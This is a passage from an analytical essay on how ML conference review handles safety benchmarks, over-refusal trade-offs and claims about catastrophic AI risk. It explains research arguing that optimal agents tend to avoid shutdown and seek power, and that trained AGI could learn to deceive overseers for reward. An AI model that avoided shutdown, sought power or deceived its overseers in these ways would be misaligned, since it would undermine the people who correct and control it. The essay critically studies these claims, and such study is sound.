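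Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalisation to new data in 89%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Birhane and colleagues also graded how far each paper connected its work to a need in society. Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no such need, 17 mentioned one without justifying the connection, and 15 explained the connection, four of them rigorously. Two papers mentioned possible negative effects of the work, and only one of those discussed them.

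Pairs of annotators coded 40% of the papers independently. Their agreement on which values a paper expressed was moderate (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was higher on social need (0.60) and negative effects (0.79), so the figures on those two topics, which are the most striking, are also more reliable.

The study is weaker evidence about reviewers because it included no rejected papers for comparison, so it can't separate what reviewers reward from what all authors write. Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write to please reviewers, so accepted papers show what authors believe reviewers value. That is plausible, but indirect. Omitting any mention of social need isn't always a fault, since a theorem about convergence may have no foreseeable social effect. But if a paper makes no claims about harm, reviewers can't have tested any.

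The figures are also dated, since the newest papers they cover are from 2019. By 2021 the NeurIPS review form had a field for harm to society, and NeurIPS now tells authors to consider negative effects, though it doesn't require a separate section on them.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with the same method on recent papers. The closest successor is *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), in which Jiang, August and colleagues searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Abstracts in AI-related fields such as computer vision again stressed performance, generalisation and novelty. This supports the earlier ranking but is less informative about harm, because authors use abstracts to advertise results and rarely have room for drawbacks. Jiang and colleagues also detected values mainly by matching words,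 and Birhane and colleagues had found that automated methods favour the values that are easiest to spot.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

A score is useful only if the test measures what its name suggests. Psychologists call this construct validity, and they came to worry about it because nobody can observe traits such as intelligence directly. The same is true of "reasoning" or "safety" in a language model.

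In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. The papers came from the proceedings of six leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, up to 2024. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers for what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made.

| Feature of the benchmark paper | Share |
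|---|---|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even when papers gave a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases, and alignment benchmarks often had this problem with terms such as "harmlessness". The coding involved judgement, and experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52). Still, reviewers had accepted all 445 papers, and nearly half offered no evidence of validity, so reviewers at these conferences evidently didn't treat such evidence as a condition of acceptance.

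The choice of questions can create false impressions even when every answer is correct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A high score on it doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) shows that selecting different subsets of a benchmark's tasks substantially changes which algorithm ranks first.

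Bean and colleagues examined how researchers build benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined how models score on them. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight for technical reasons, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models similarly. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly did, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks for the same concept were close to zero or negative.

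Desai and colleagues used shared format (how answers were collected and scored) and shared concept (the subject tested) to predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. Format had about twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138).

BBQ, a popular bias test, asks questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. For example, it might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

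They also warn against treating weak correlations between safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are badly made. Safety may consist of several different things that depend on the user and the setting, in which case good tests of different parts could disagree. Each benchmark could then be sound, but a general claim of safety based on any one of them would be harder to support.

### A paper that claims to make a model safer

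Suppose a paper tests a new training method on a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. The original model refuses 80% of them and the retrained model refuses 84%. The authors conclude that their method makes language models safer.

| What has to be true | What reviewers usually ask for |
|---|---|
| The retrained model scored higher | A table of results |
| The gain isn't luck | Variance: repeated runs and error bars |
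| The new idea produced the gain | Ablations |
| The method beats the alternatives | Strong, well-tuned baselines |
| The score reflects safety and not some other trait | Usually nothing |
| The model also does better on other safety tests | Sometimes another benchmark |
| The model behaves more safely once people use it | Usually nothing |

A gain of four points is only 16 more refusals out of 400. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.80 × 0.20/400 + 0.84 × 0.16/400), or 2.7 points, so the gain is about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. Comparing the models request by request would usually reduce the error. A good reviewer would ask for more runs and might find that the claimed improvement disappears.

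Even if the gain survives all of this, the retrained model may have become more likely to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Desai and colleagues found that models with high refusal scores tended to do worse on tests for over-refusal, so the authors would need to report both. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, describes an extreme case. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models label behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe cases that the model finds. A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of unsafe cases, p, so its score is 2p/(1 + p). On R-Judge this comes to 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. An uninformed baseline would have revealed the problem, but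 most NeurIPS papers in 2018 lacked one.

A benchmark score may also reflect a model's general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it studied correlated closely with models' general capabilities and training compute. On such a benchmark, any method that makes a model more capable would look like progress in safety.

Even a benchmark about one narrow behaviour can measure several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested whether HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, measures a single tendency to refuse. Assuming several separate traits predicted models' responses far better than assuming one. A method could therefore raise the average score by improving refusals of one kind of request while leaving the rest unchanged.

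The link between a benchmark score and a model's behaviour in deployment is the hardest to check. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the benchmarks it surveyed (68%) test only a model's answer to a single message. Real users hold conversations, and agents take many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour, and cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use.

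*Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports on interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that safety evaluations inform important decisions, but none of the evaluations they described for this purpose were published benchmarks. One developer admitted to not really knowing how, or whether, anyone used their benchmark.

Reviewers can't observe deployment, and they can't reasonably demand a year of user data from every academic group, but they could ask authors to claim less. An experiment can support the claim "our method raises refusals on this benchmark by four points," while "our method makes models safer" depends on the last three rows of the table. NeurIPS already tells reviewers to check that claims have good support, so its rules allow this objection, but the reviewers decide whether to raise it.

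### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. They are public standards of the kind Longino requires, and a claim that a critic can test is better than one that rests on the author's reputation. A student at an unknown university can download a dataset and show that a famous laboratory's method doesn't work as well as a simpler one. That would have been much harder when a small circle of researchers judged demonstrations by how impressed they were.

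Benchmarks have also contributed to real progress. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, write that machine learning researchers adopted shared datasets because they needed to measure progress on concrete tasks more rigorously. DARPA funded a speech recognition benchmark, and David Aha, a graduate student, made many datasets freely available online. Benchmarks were later central to advances in deep learning, the approach behind today's language models.

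Critics reply that this success had a drawback. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that the focus on benchmarks led to a monoculture. If researchers need a record score for a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. Several older approaches faded quickly after the boom in deep learning around 2014, and Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that favour methods whose scores rise with more data and computing power. The older approaches may also have faded because deep learning worked better. The history can't separate the two explanations, because it doesn't show how the field would have developed with different benchmarks.

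Benchmarks are easiest to defend where the test closely resembles the goal. Someone who wants a recording transcribed cares how many words the system gets wrong, and a speech benchmark can count those errors. Benchmarks are much harder to defend for safety, where researchers don't agree on a definition and the available tests often rank models differently. A record of benchmark improvements is therefore good evidence that a researcher can make systems perform better on well-defined tasks, but much weaker evidence that the researcher understands which systems are dangerous.

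### The same score in different research areas

If reviewers favour some kinds of work, the same score might not mean the same thing in every area. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026, sorted into topics by content. Among papers with an average score near 5.0, the acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful.

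That is the largest ratio they found, and it exaggerates the typical difference because it compares the extremes among 55 topics and pools six years in which the scale drifted. In ten fast-growing topics, for example, the median score fell from 5.46 in 2025 to 4.29 in 2026, so a 5.0 went from below the median to above it. That drift alone would make topics with most of their papers in 2026 look easy to publish in.

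In 2026, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics at a score near 5.0 was 6.18 percentage points. Part of this gap is noise, since chance alone would produce a median gap of about five points if every topic had 75 papers and the same 30% acceptance rate at that score. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence with a joint test of whether a paper's topic helps predict acceptance once its score and year are known. It did help, and an improvement that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, even in the stricter versions of their test. Topic seems to matter, but the difference between most pairs of topics is probably small.

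Fashion may be part of the explanation. The ten fast-growing topics, which include LLM agents and mathematical reasoning, had an average acceptance rate of 32.5% in 2026. Ten established topics with little or no growth, such as transfer learning and graph neural networks, averaged 24.6%, although their median scores were almost the same. In 2025 the averages were 40.5% and 27.5%. (Xu and colleagues give the 2025 gap as 16 points, but their own figures differ by 13.)

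These data don't show that area chairs were unfair, because reviewers in one area may score more strictly, and an area chair who knows this may be right to accept a paper with a lower score. Xu and colleagues object that outsiders can't tell a justified correction from a bias, because the conference doesn't record how area chairs interpret scores. Their study covers only ICLR, but NeurIPS concedes a similar problem in its advice to area chairs, which says that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't" and that new approaches can't be expected to match the state of the art at first.

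### Whether the 2026 reforms widen what reviewers can reward

NeurIPS introduced its five contribution types in 2026, and authors can't change their choice after they submit.

| Contribution type | What the paper offers | How reviewers should adjust |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anything that doesn't fit another type | Apply the ordinary criteria |
| Theory | Analysis and proofs | Don't penalise a lack of experiments |
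| Use-inspired | A design for a specific real-world need | Expect unusual datasets and check that the need is real |
| Concept and feasibility | A bold idea too broad to validate in one paper | Require strong support and a higher level of novelty and significance |
| Negative results | An understanding of why something fails | Require a surprising result, deeper analysis and high significance |

The theory type clearly relaxes the demand for benchmark gains, because theorists no longer have to add experiments to satisfy reviewers who expect them. The last two types relax it less than they seem to. Few negative results are as important as the one NeurIPS gives as an example, a famous 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues which showed that the usual explanations could not account for how well neural networks perform on new data.

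Requiring negative results to be surprising also rewards correcting false beliefs more than preventing them. Suppose twenty groups independently test a method that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a gain by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A group that sees a gain can submit an ordinary paper about a new method that works. The others have found that an untested method fails, which surprises nobody. Their result becomes surprising only after the mistaken paper has persuaded people.

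The other reform, at NeurIPS (2026), goes further. It renamed the Datasets and Benchmarks track the Evaluations and Datasets track and made evaluation itself a subject of research. Authors can submit an audit of an existing benchmark, an attempt to reproduce earlier results, or a study of how different test designs lead to different conclusions. None of these has to introduce a model or beat a baseline. The track's papers appear in the same proceedings as the main track's, and NeurIPS aims to review them as strictly, so an audit should count as much towards a researcher's conference standing as a new method does.

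The track also addresses the weakness that Bean and colleagues found. Anyone who submits a dataset must explain which claims it can support, under what assumptions and with what limits, and NeurIPS asks reviewers of every submission to consider the claims that its authors base on their evaluations. Negative results must be rigorous, but the track's guidelines don't repeat the main track's requirement that they contradict a popular belief.

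There is some reason to expect such changes to work. *Measuring what Matters* appeared in the old Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2025, so NeurIPS was already publishing criticism of benchmarks before it widened the scope. Xu and colleagues also describe a precedent at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. In 2023 its organisers matched reviewers to types of contribution, and unconventional types were no longer at a disadvantage. However, ACL changed who reviewed the papers, whereas the NeurIPS contribution types mainly change what reviewers read before they start. Acceptance rates by type would help show whether that is enough.

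The separate track can also send a claim and the evidence against it to different reviewers. The paper about the safer model would normally go to the main track, because its contribution is a method. A study showing that its benchmark doesn't measure safety would go to Evaluations and Datasets. The conference could accept both papers in the same year without any reviewer having compared them.

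## Which claims about catastrophic risk reviewers have judged

Premise 3 of the argument from standing is that some of the claims reviewers examine bear on catastrophic AI risk. Some clearly do. NeurIPS has published a theorem about when an artificial agent benefits from gaining power, and ICML has published a paper that asserts an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or an equally grave permanent loss) in its title. But an argument about catastrophe contains several kinds of claim, and conference review tests some of them much better than others.

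### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a researcher alarmed about AI argues as follows. A theorem shows that in certain simplified worlds, most goals are easier to reach with more power. Future AI systems will therefore tend to seek power. There is a 10% chance that this leads to humans losing control by 2070, so governments should restrict the training of the largest models. This argument has four parts: a theorem (or it could be an experiment), an extrapolation to future systems, a forecast, and a judgement about what to do.

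A researcher who dismisses catastrophic risk can make an argument with the same structure. The researcher reports an experiment in which language models fail at some kind of planning, then concludes that systems built this way will never plan well enough to be dangerous, that the chance of catastrophe is therefore negligible, and that public money should go to other problems.

| Kind of claim | What would test it | Main track | Position track | Ethics review |
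|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem or experiment | Checking the proof or repeating the experiment | Reviewers judge whether it is sound | Reviewers judge whether it supports the position | Covers only how the authors did the work and whom it might harm |
| Extrapolation to future systems | Evidence from systems that are closer to the future ones | Reviewers can ask the authors to claim less | Reviewers judge the reasoning and evidence | Outside its remit |
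| Forecast | Waiting, or the forecaster's record on similar questions | Seldom part of the contribution | Reviewers judge the reasoning but can't check the outcome | Outside its remit |
| Judgement of what to do | Evidence about the effects, and argument about values | Seldom part of the contribution | Reviewers judge how well the authors argue for it | Covers only what to do about the paper itself |

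The main track suits theorems and experiments best. Its reviewers can also object to an extrapolation, since they have to judge whether a paper supports its claims. But authors can usually meet the objection by changing "will" to "may" in the conclusion. This makes the paper more accurate without testing the extrapolation, and readers who already believed the stronger version will probably still believe it.

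### What ethics review covers

Ethics review seems a natural place to examine the dangers of AI. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. A year later it introduced a checklist with questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the checklist as a way to encourage responsible research. ICML still asks main-track authors for an impact statement, but it exempts position papers because the papers themselves should explain their impact.

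Statements and checklists may make authors think about harms they would otherwise have ignored, but they ask authors about the effects of their own paper. A researcher who proposes a slightly faster training method can honestly answer that the paper adds little to any danger, even if thousands of such papers together add a great deal.

When a reviewer flags a paper for a possible ethical problem, an ethics reviewer writes an additional assessment. These assessments inform the committee's discussion, but the area chairs and those above them decide whether to accept the paper. NeurIPS had 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, alongside more than 8,000 ordinary reviewers. ICML 2026 had 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 submissions, or one for every 440. The workload is manageable only because ordinary reviewers send them so few papers.

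Reviewers disagree widely about which papers to send to ethics review. Among the 882 papers that two committees reviewed in 2021, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Flagging at random would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882) and about 44 disagreements. The committees did only slightly better, disagreeing on 39 papers, or 11% fewer. On acceptance decisions, they disagreed 35% less than expected by chance.

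Three papers are too few for a precise estimate, but 39 of the 42 papers that either committee flagged would have gone to ethics review under only one of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. Clearer instructions might therefore help more than additional ethics reviewers, who can't assess a paper that nobody flags.

Even perfectly consistent ethics review would not test premise 3. An ethics reviewer might ask whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a tool would make surveillance easier. A prediction that AI will or won't stay under human control raises no such concern.

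### What a position paper has to do

Position tracks are the only tracks at these conferences designed for arguments about what should be done. ICML opened the first in 2024. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) mentioned the AI safety community in its list of suggested topics. The lists for 2025 and 2026 don't mention it, but the calls invite papers on any aspect of machine learning, and authors have continued to submit arguments about catastrophe.

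ICML said in its 2025 call that reviewers would judge papers mainly on whether they presented a compelling position that deserved more exposure in the field. It listed seven criteria: a clear position, support, significance, potential for discussion, treatment of alternative views, clear writing, and context. Under potential for discussion, it added that "the reviewer need not agree with the stated position."

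Support is the criterion closest to truth, since it requires clear reasoning and, where appropriate, evidence. But under these rules, a reviewer who finds a position well supported should recommend acceptance even if they think it is probably false. This is sensible for a forum for debate, because if reviewers accepted only positions they shared, the track would publish what the field already believes. Acceptance therefore means that reviewers found a position worth discussing, whether or not they agreed with it.

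ICML made the rules somewhat stricter in 2026. Papers must now identify plausible steps towards their aims and who should take them. A position must also be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives."

It is unclear how the falsifiability requirement applies to arguments about catastrophe. A forecast that humans will lose control of AI by 2070 is falsifiable, but reviewers can't wait until 2070 to test it. The claim that governments should restrict large models rests partly on values, such as how much growth a society should give up to avoid a small chance of disaster. Evidence can undermine the factual premises of such a recommendation but can't refute its value judgments. If reviewers applied the requirement strictly, they would have to reject many of the recommendations that the track exists to publish, so they presumably apply it loosely.

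NeurIPS started its position paper track in 2025 and rewrote the criteria a year later. It now judges position papers for novelty, rigour and significance, as in its other tracks, but accepts a wider range of methods, including some from other disciplines. It encourages a section on opposing views, which ICML requires. The new criteria require claims about machine learning systems to rest on appropriate technical research, and they do not excuse a weak argument because the position is urgent or important.

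The rule about urgency matters for catastrophic risk because the case for acting depends so heavily on the stakes. The argument is that if extinction is possible, even weak evidence may justify precautions. That may be right, but it would be a poor principle for accepting papers, because authors could then make up for thin evidence by describing a worse disaster.

### How many position papers get in

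| Stage at the NeurIPS 2025 position track | Papers |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 657 |
| Left after withdrawals and desk rejections | 496 |
| Accepted | 40 |

Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) reported the number of submissions in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* while they were chairing the track. The track accepted 40 of 496 papers, or 8%, compared with 24.5% in the main track. At the main track's rate, it would have accepted about 122.

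NeurIPS (2025) chose to accept few papers so that it could give each more attention, including new presentation formats and advice on communication, so the low acceptance rate does not mean that 92% of the arguments were bad. It turned down some excellent papers because they needed specialised knowledge or concentrated on technical methods. It also told authors rejected despite high scores that they were in good company. An author whose paper on catastrophic risk was rejected there learned very little about the quality of the argument.

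Authors also couldn't reply to reviews in the usual way, because NeurIPS replaced the rebuttal with a survey, in which authors could say how they would change the paper, and a separate procedure for reporting misconduct by reviewers. The organisers cited research suggesting that rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. Dropping the rebuttal may be reasonable for a paper with a table of results, but an argument depends more on what its terms mean, and one sentence from the author may be enough to correct a reviewer who has misunderstood a term.

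About 35% of the reviewers were unresponsive, according to NeurIPS (2026), and the organisers had to find emergency replacements. Many people also thought the track was biased against technical topics. The organisers accept that their reviewers may have been skewed towards certain kinds of expertise. For 2026 they restored the discussion between authors and reviewers, adopted the penalties used in the other tracks, and began recruiting reviewers from a pool shared with those tracks.

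The shared reviewer pool may help check technical claims, because a regular reviewer of reinforcement learning papers is well placed to notice when a position paper misuses such a paper. It could also make the track less open to arguments from economics or political science, which that reviewer may find unfamiliar or hard to assess.

Kim and colleagues count 743 position papers and 23,918 main-track submissions to ICML 2026. The 26.6% acceptance rate covers both tracks. Because position papers made up only 3% of the total, the combined rate would be almost the same whether ICML had accepted a tenth of them or half.

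### Desk rejections for AI-written text

In 2026 the NeurIPS position track allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. To enforce this, the chairs ran all of the roughly 970 submissions through Pangram's detector, which divides a text into short passages and reports the share it classes as AI-generated.

NeurIPS desk-rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions. The chairs rejected 77 on the detector's score alone. Another 79 had somewhat lower scores but also had other grounds for suspicion, such as an author who had submitted several papers alone. In the remaining 22, the detector classed at least half the text as AI-generated, and the authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. The chairs also asked 123 authors for evidence. If none had supplied it, the total would have reached 301, or 31% of submissions.

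On its default setting, the detector classed every passage as AI-generated in 28.2% of position papers, compared with 2.1% of a sample from the Evaluations and Datasets track. A position paper is easier to produce with a language model because it needs no dataset or experiment. The chairs argue that AI-generated text is often slick but can depart from what its authors meant, and that submitting it shifts the work of checking onto reviewers.

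Arguments are especially hard to review. Reviewers can check an experiment for a missing baseline, but in a position paper they have little to examine except the prose, and fluent prose hides gaps in reasoning well.

The chairs tested the detector before relying on it. It flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones, such as proofreading. But each test used only ten short samples, which is too few to rule out an occasional false accusation among 970 papers. The rejections also aren't evidence about whether the arguments for catastrophe were good, since both people and models can write valid or careless arguments.

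### A theorem about power

Four accepted papers show how these rules apply to actual claims about risk. Because the sample is small and includes only well-known, accepted papers, it can't show how often reviewers examine or reject such claims. Acceptance shows that a committee was willing to see a paper's claims published, but not whether it tested each one.

The most mathematical of the four comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021). The paper's theorem concerns Markov decision processes, a standard way to model a world as a set of states that an agent moves between by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

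Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, they measure it as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in s itself, V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The average runs over many possible reward functions. A state has high power if an agent that starts there can do well under most of them.

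A small example shows why optimal agents would tend towards such states. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to shutdown, and the right path leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three other endings, A, B or C. The agent stays forever in whichever ending it chooses and maximizes its average reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward falls on A, B or C. So 75% of these reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, although none of them includes a term for survival. If the right path led to 99 endings, the figure would be 99%.

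Turner and colleagues prove a far more general version. In environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Reviewers can check a result like this because it has definitions and a proof, and a mistake would count as one whether the reader is alarmed about the risk or dismissive of it. Checking it thoroughly is a lot of work, though, since the submitted version had 12 pages of main text and 30 more of references and appendices.

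The theorem doesn't establish a danger without further claims. "Most reward functions" counts every function in a set equally, but developers choose a reward function for a purpose. If they reliably choose one of the six assignments under which shutdown is best, the other 18 don't matter. A worried reader can reply that developers often fail to specify what they want, and that if their mistakes are scattered across the possibilities, more of them will lead to reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how developers make mistakes, which a theorem about optimal policies can't establish.

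The extrapolation also requires that trained systems behave like optimal policies. Real systems are never fully optimal, and in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world, which the model does not account for. The paper acknowledges both limits.

The wording of the paper's abstract also changed. The submitted version said that for most beliefs one might hold about an agent's reward function, one should expect optimal policies to seek power. The published version says that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. Whether or not a reviewer asked for the change, the published wording is closer to what the theorem proves, because it is a claim about how many reward functions have this property rather than about what to expect of an agent.

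Alex Turner later became much more critical of how people might use the result. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his 2019 forum post describing an earlier version of it. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment," the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He objected that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

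In training, reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. The resulting system need not have reward as its goal or act to maximise it, just as a person raised on praise need not spend adulthood maximising praise. If so, knowing which policies are optimal for a reward function is little help in predicting what system training with it will produce. In his note, Turner points to follow-up work that moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically.

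Turner's 2023 note is about the forum post, not the NeurIPS paper. But both rely on optimal policies, so his objection also applies when someone uses the paper to predict how trained systems will behave. The objection does not affect the theorem itself. Turner and the committee that accepted the paper could both be right, because they judged different claims.

Before NeurIPS accepted the paper, a critic outside the conference had raised the problem in an online discussion with Turner, asking why it was useful to prove things about this class of environments and warning against citing the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about alignment. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

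### An argument from how models are trained

In the second case, the paper is mainly an extrapolation. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could learn to deceive people to receive higher reward if developers train it much as they train today's most capable models. AGI roughly means AI that matches or surpasses people at most important intellectual tasks. They argue that such training could also lead AGI to acquire goals of its own that carry over to new situations, and to pursue those goals by seeking power. They review emerging evidence for each of these properties.

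ICLR published this paper as an ordinary conference paper in 2024, although its abstract calls it a position paper. It seems to have been the first paper at a leading machine learning conference to make a general case that misaligned AI is an existential risk. So review for ordinary papers does not exclude such arguments, and a committee can accept an extrapolation as a contribution in its own right if it finds the reasoning good enough.

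In the ICLR abstract, Ngo and colleagues set out to examine the technical difficulty of giving hypothetical AGI systems goals that match human interests. They end by describing systems that "would be difficult to align and may appear aligned even when they are not," but they don't claim that people would lose control of the world. In the abstract of their preprint, first posted in 2022 and since revised, they argue more boldly that AGI could learn goals that conflict with human interests unless people make a substantial effort to prevent it.

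Both abstracts depend on the word "could". A claim that something could happen is true if its probability is 90%, and arguably also if it is 1%. A reviewer who put the chance of a power-seeking AGI at 1% and one who put it at 90% could therefore both approve the paper, so their agreement to publish would not narrow that range. A reader who cites the paper as evidence that the probability is high is adding a forecast that the committee did not need to consider.

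The paper does not estimate how likely the outcome is, and it would have been much less credible if it had given a probability without a method for estimating one. Even a committee that examined every step carefully would therefore have left that question open, and it is the one on which alarmed and dismissive researchers differ most.

### Two positions at ICML 2025

ICML's position track accepted a much stronger statement a year later. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing power. People influence economies, cultures and states partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because those institutions need them. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

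Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI replaces human work and thought, institutions will need people less and so have less reason to serve their interests. Losing influence in one area can then cause people to lose it in another, since economic power shapes politics and culture. They conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the systems they depend on, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

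Machine learning expertise helps with only part of this argument. A specialist can judge whether AI is likely to replace a given kind of work, but it takes knowledge of political science and economic history to judge whether governments neglect people whose labour they no longer need. It is harder still to tell whether the different losses reinforce one another more strongly than they provoke resistance. Reviewers can ask for better evidence on all these points without being able to assess the evidence they receive. Readers outside the conference have asked for more concrete scenarios and firmer support for the empirical claims.

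ICML requires titles in this track to state the paper's position, which can mislead readers. This title states as fact that humanity faces an existential risk, while the argument is that certain changes could lead to a catastrophe. Someone who sees only the title in the proceedings of a leading conference might think that reviewers had confirmed it. Under their criteria, the reviewers accepted that the position was supported well enough to deserve discussion.

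In the same year, the track accepted *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, in which Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that aiming for AGI makes it harder for the field to choose good goals. They describe six traps. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same term believe they share a goal when they don't. Another is "supercharging bad science", in which a vague goal encourages poorly designed research. They also warn against treating the choice of goals as a neutral technical matter and against excluding other disciplines and communities from it. They recommend that researchers set more specific goals, pursue several worthwhile ones at once, and include more kinds of people in choosing them.

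This is mainly a judgement about what to do. Reviewers could check parts of it, such as whether researchers use "AGI" in incompatible ways. The recommendation also depends on how much the field would lose by giving up a shared ambition, which no experiment can settle.

The argument by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doesn't depend on advanced AI being harmless, and it is compatible with the paper on gradual disempowerment, which concerns the cumulative effect of many small advances. But if they are right about the illusion of consensus, that affects how much agreement between reviewers means. Two reviewers might approve the same sentence about what AGI could do without agreeing on a claim, because one pictures a very good office assistant and the other a system that can outthink any human institution.

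Other papers in the track recommend still other priorities. One that ICML selected for a talk in 2025 argues that AI safety should prioritise the future of work (listed in dblp's bibliography, *42nd ICML 2025*, 2025). The organisers intended the track to publish competing priorities, so a researcher can't settle a dispute about priorities by pointing out that ICML accepted a paper on one side.

### Who checks the steps in between

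A defender of conference review can reply that science always tests large claims in pieces. For a bridge, one engineer tests the steel and another surveys the ground, and each piece of work is more reliable because a specialist has checked it. Similarly, reviewers who check a theorem about power, an experiment on deception and a study of automation are testing the case for catastrophic risk, even if none of them thinks about catastrophe, because the case would fail if these pieces kept proving wrong.

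The reply is right that individual theorems and experiments matter. An argument that relies on a false theorem is flawed, however wise its conclusion sounds, and both sides would have less to reason from if the field published no relevant theorems or experiments.

Someone also has to check that a theorem applies to the systems in question, and that the conclusions drawn from it go no further than the theorem supports. The later doubts about the relevance of the theorem about power concern this check. The proof can be correct even if the theorem does not apply to trained systems, and a main-track committee could accept the paper without judging whether it does.

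Reviewing a theorem's proof can change an estimate of catastrophic risk less than reviewing whether the theorem applies to future systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks a theorem has a 90% chance of being correct, a 40% chance of applying to future systems if it is correct, and that catastrophe has a 30% chance of following if it applies. The chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 10.8%. If a careful review of the proof raised the 90% to 99%, the result would rise only to 11.9%. If a careful review of the extrapolation instead lowered the 40% to 20%, the result would fall to 5.4%.

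Review is therefore most useful when it checks the most uncertain part of an argument, which for catastrophic risk is seldom the proof. This also applies to arguments that dismiss the risk. Showing conclusively that a current model fails a planning test adds little to such an argument if the main uncertainty is whether later models will fail too.

Reviewers do judge some of the connecting steps. The ICLR committee that accepted the paper by Ngo and colleagues judged an argument made up almost entirely of them, and position-track reviewers are supposed to ask whether the reasoning supports the position. But the standard is necessarily lower than for a theorem, because an extrapolation can be wrong without containing an invalid line that a reviewer could reject it for. Most reviewers of position papers also see only one argument at a time, and ICML draws them from a different pool than the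 reviewers of the technical work that the argument cites.

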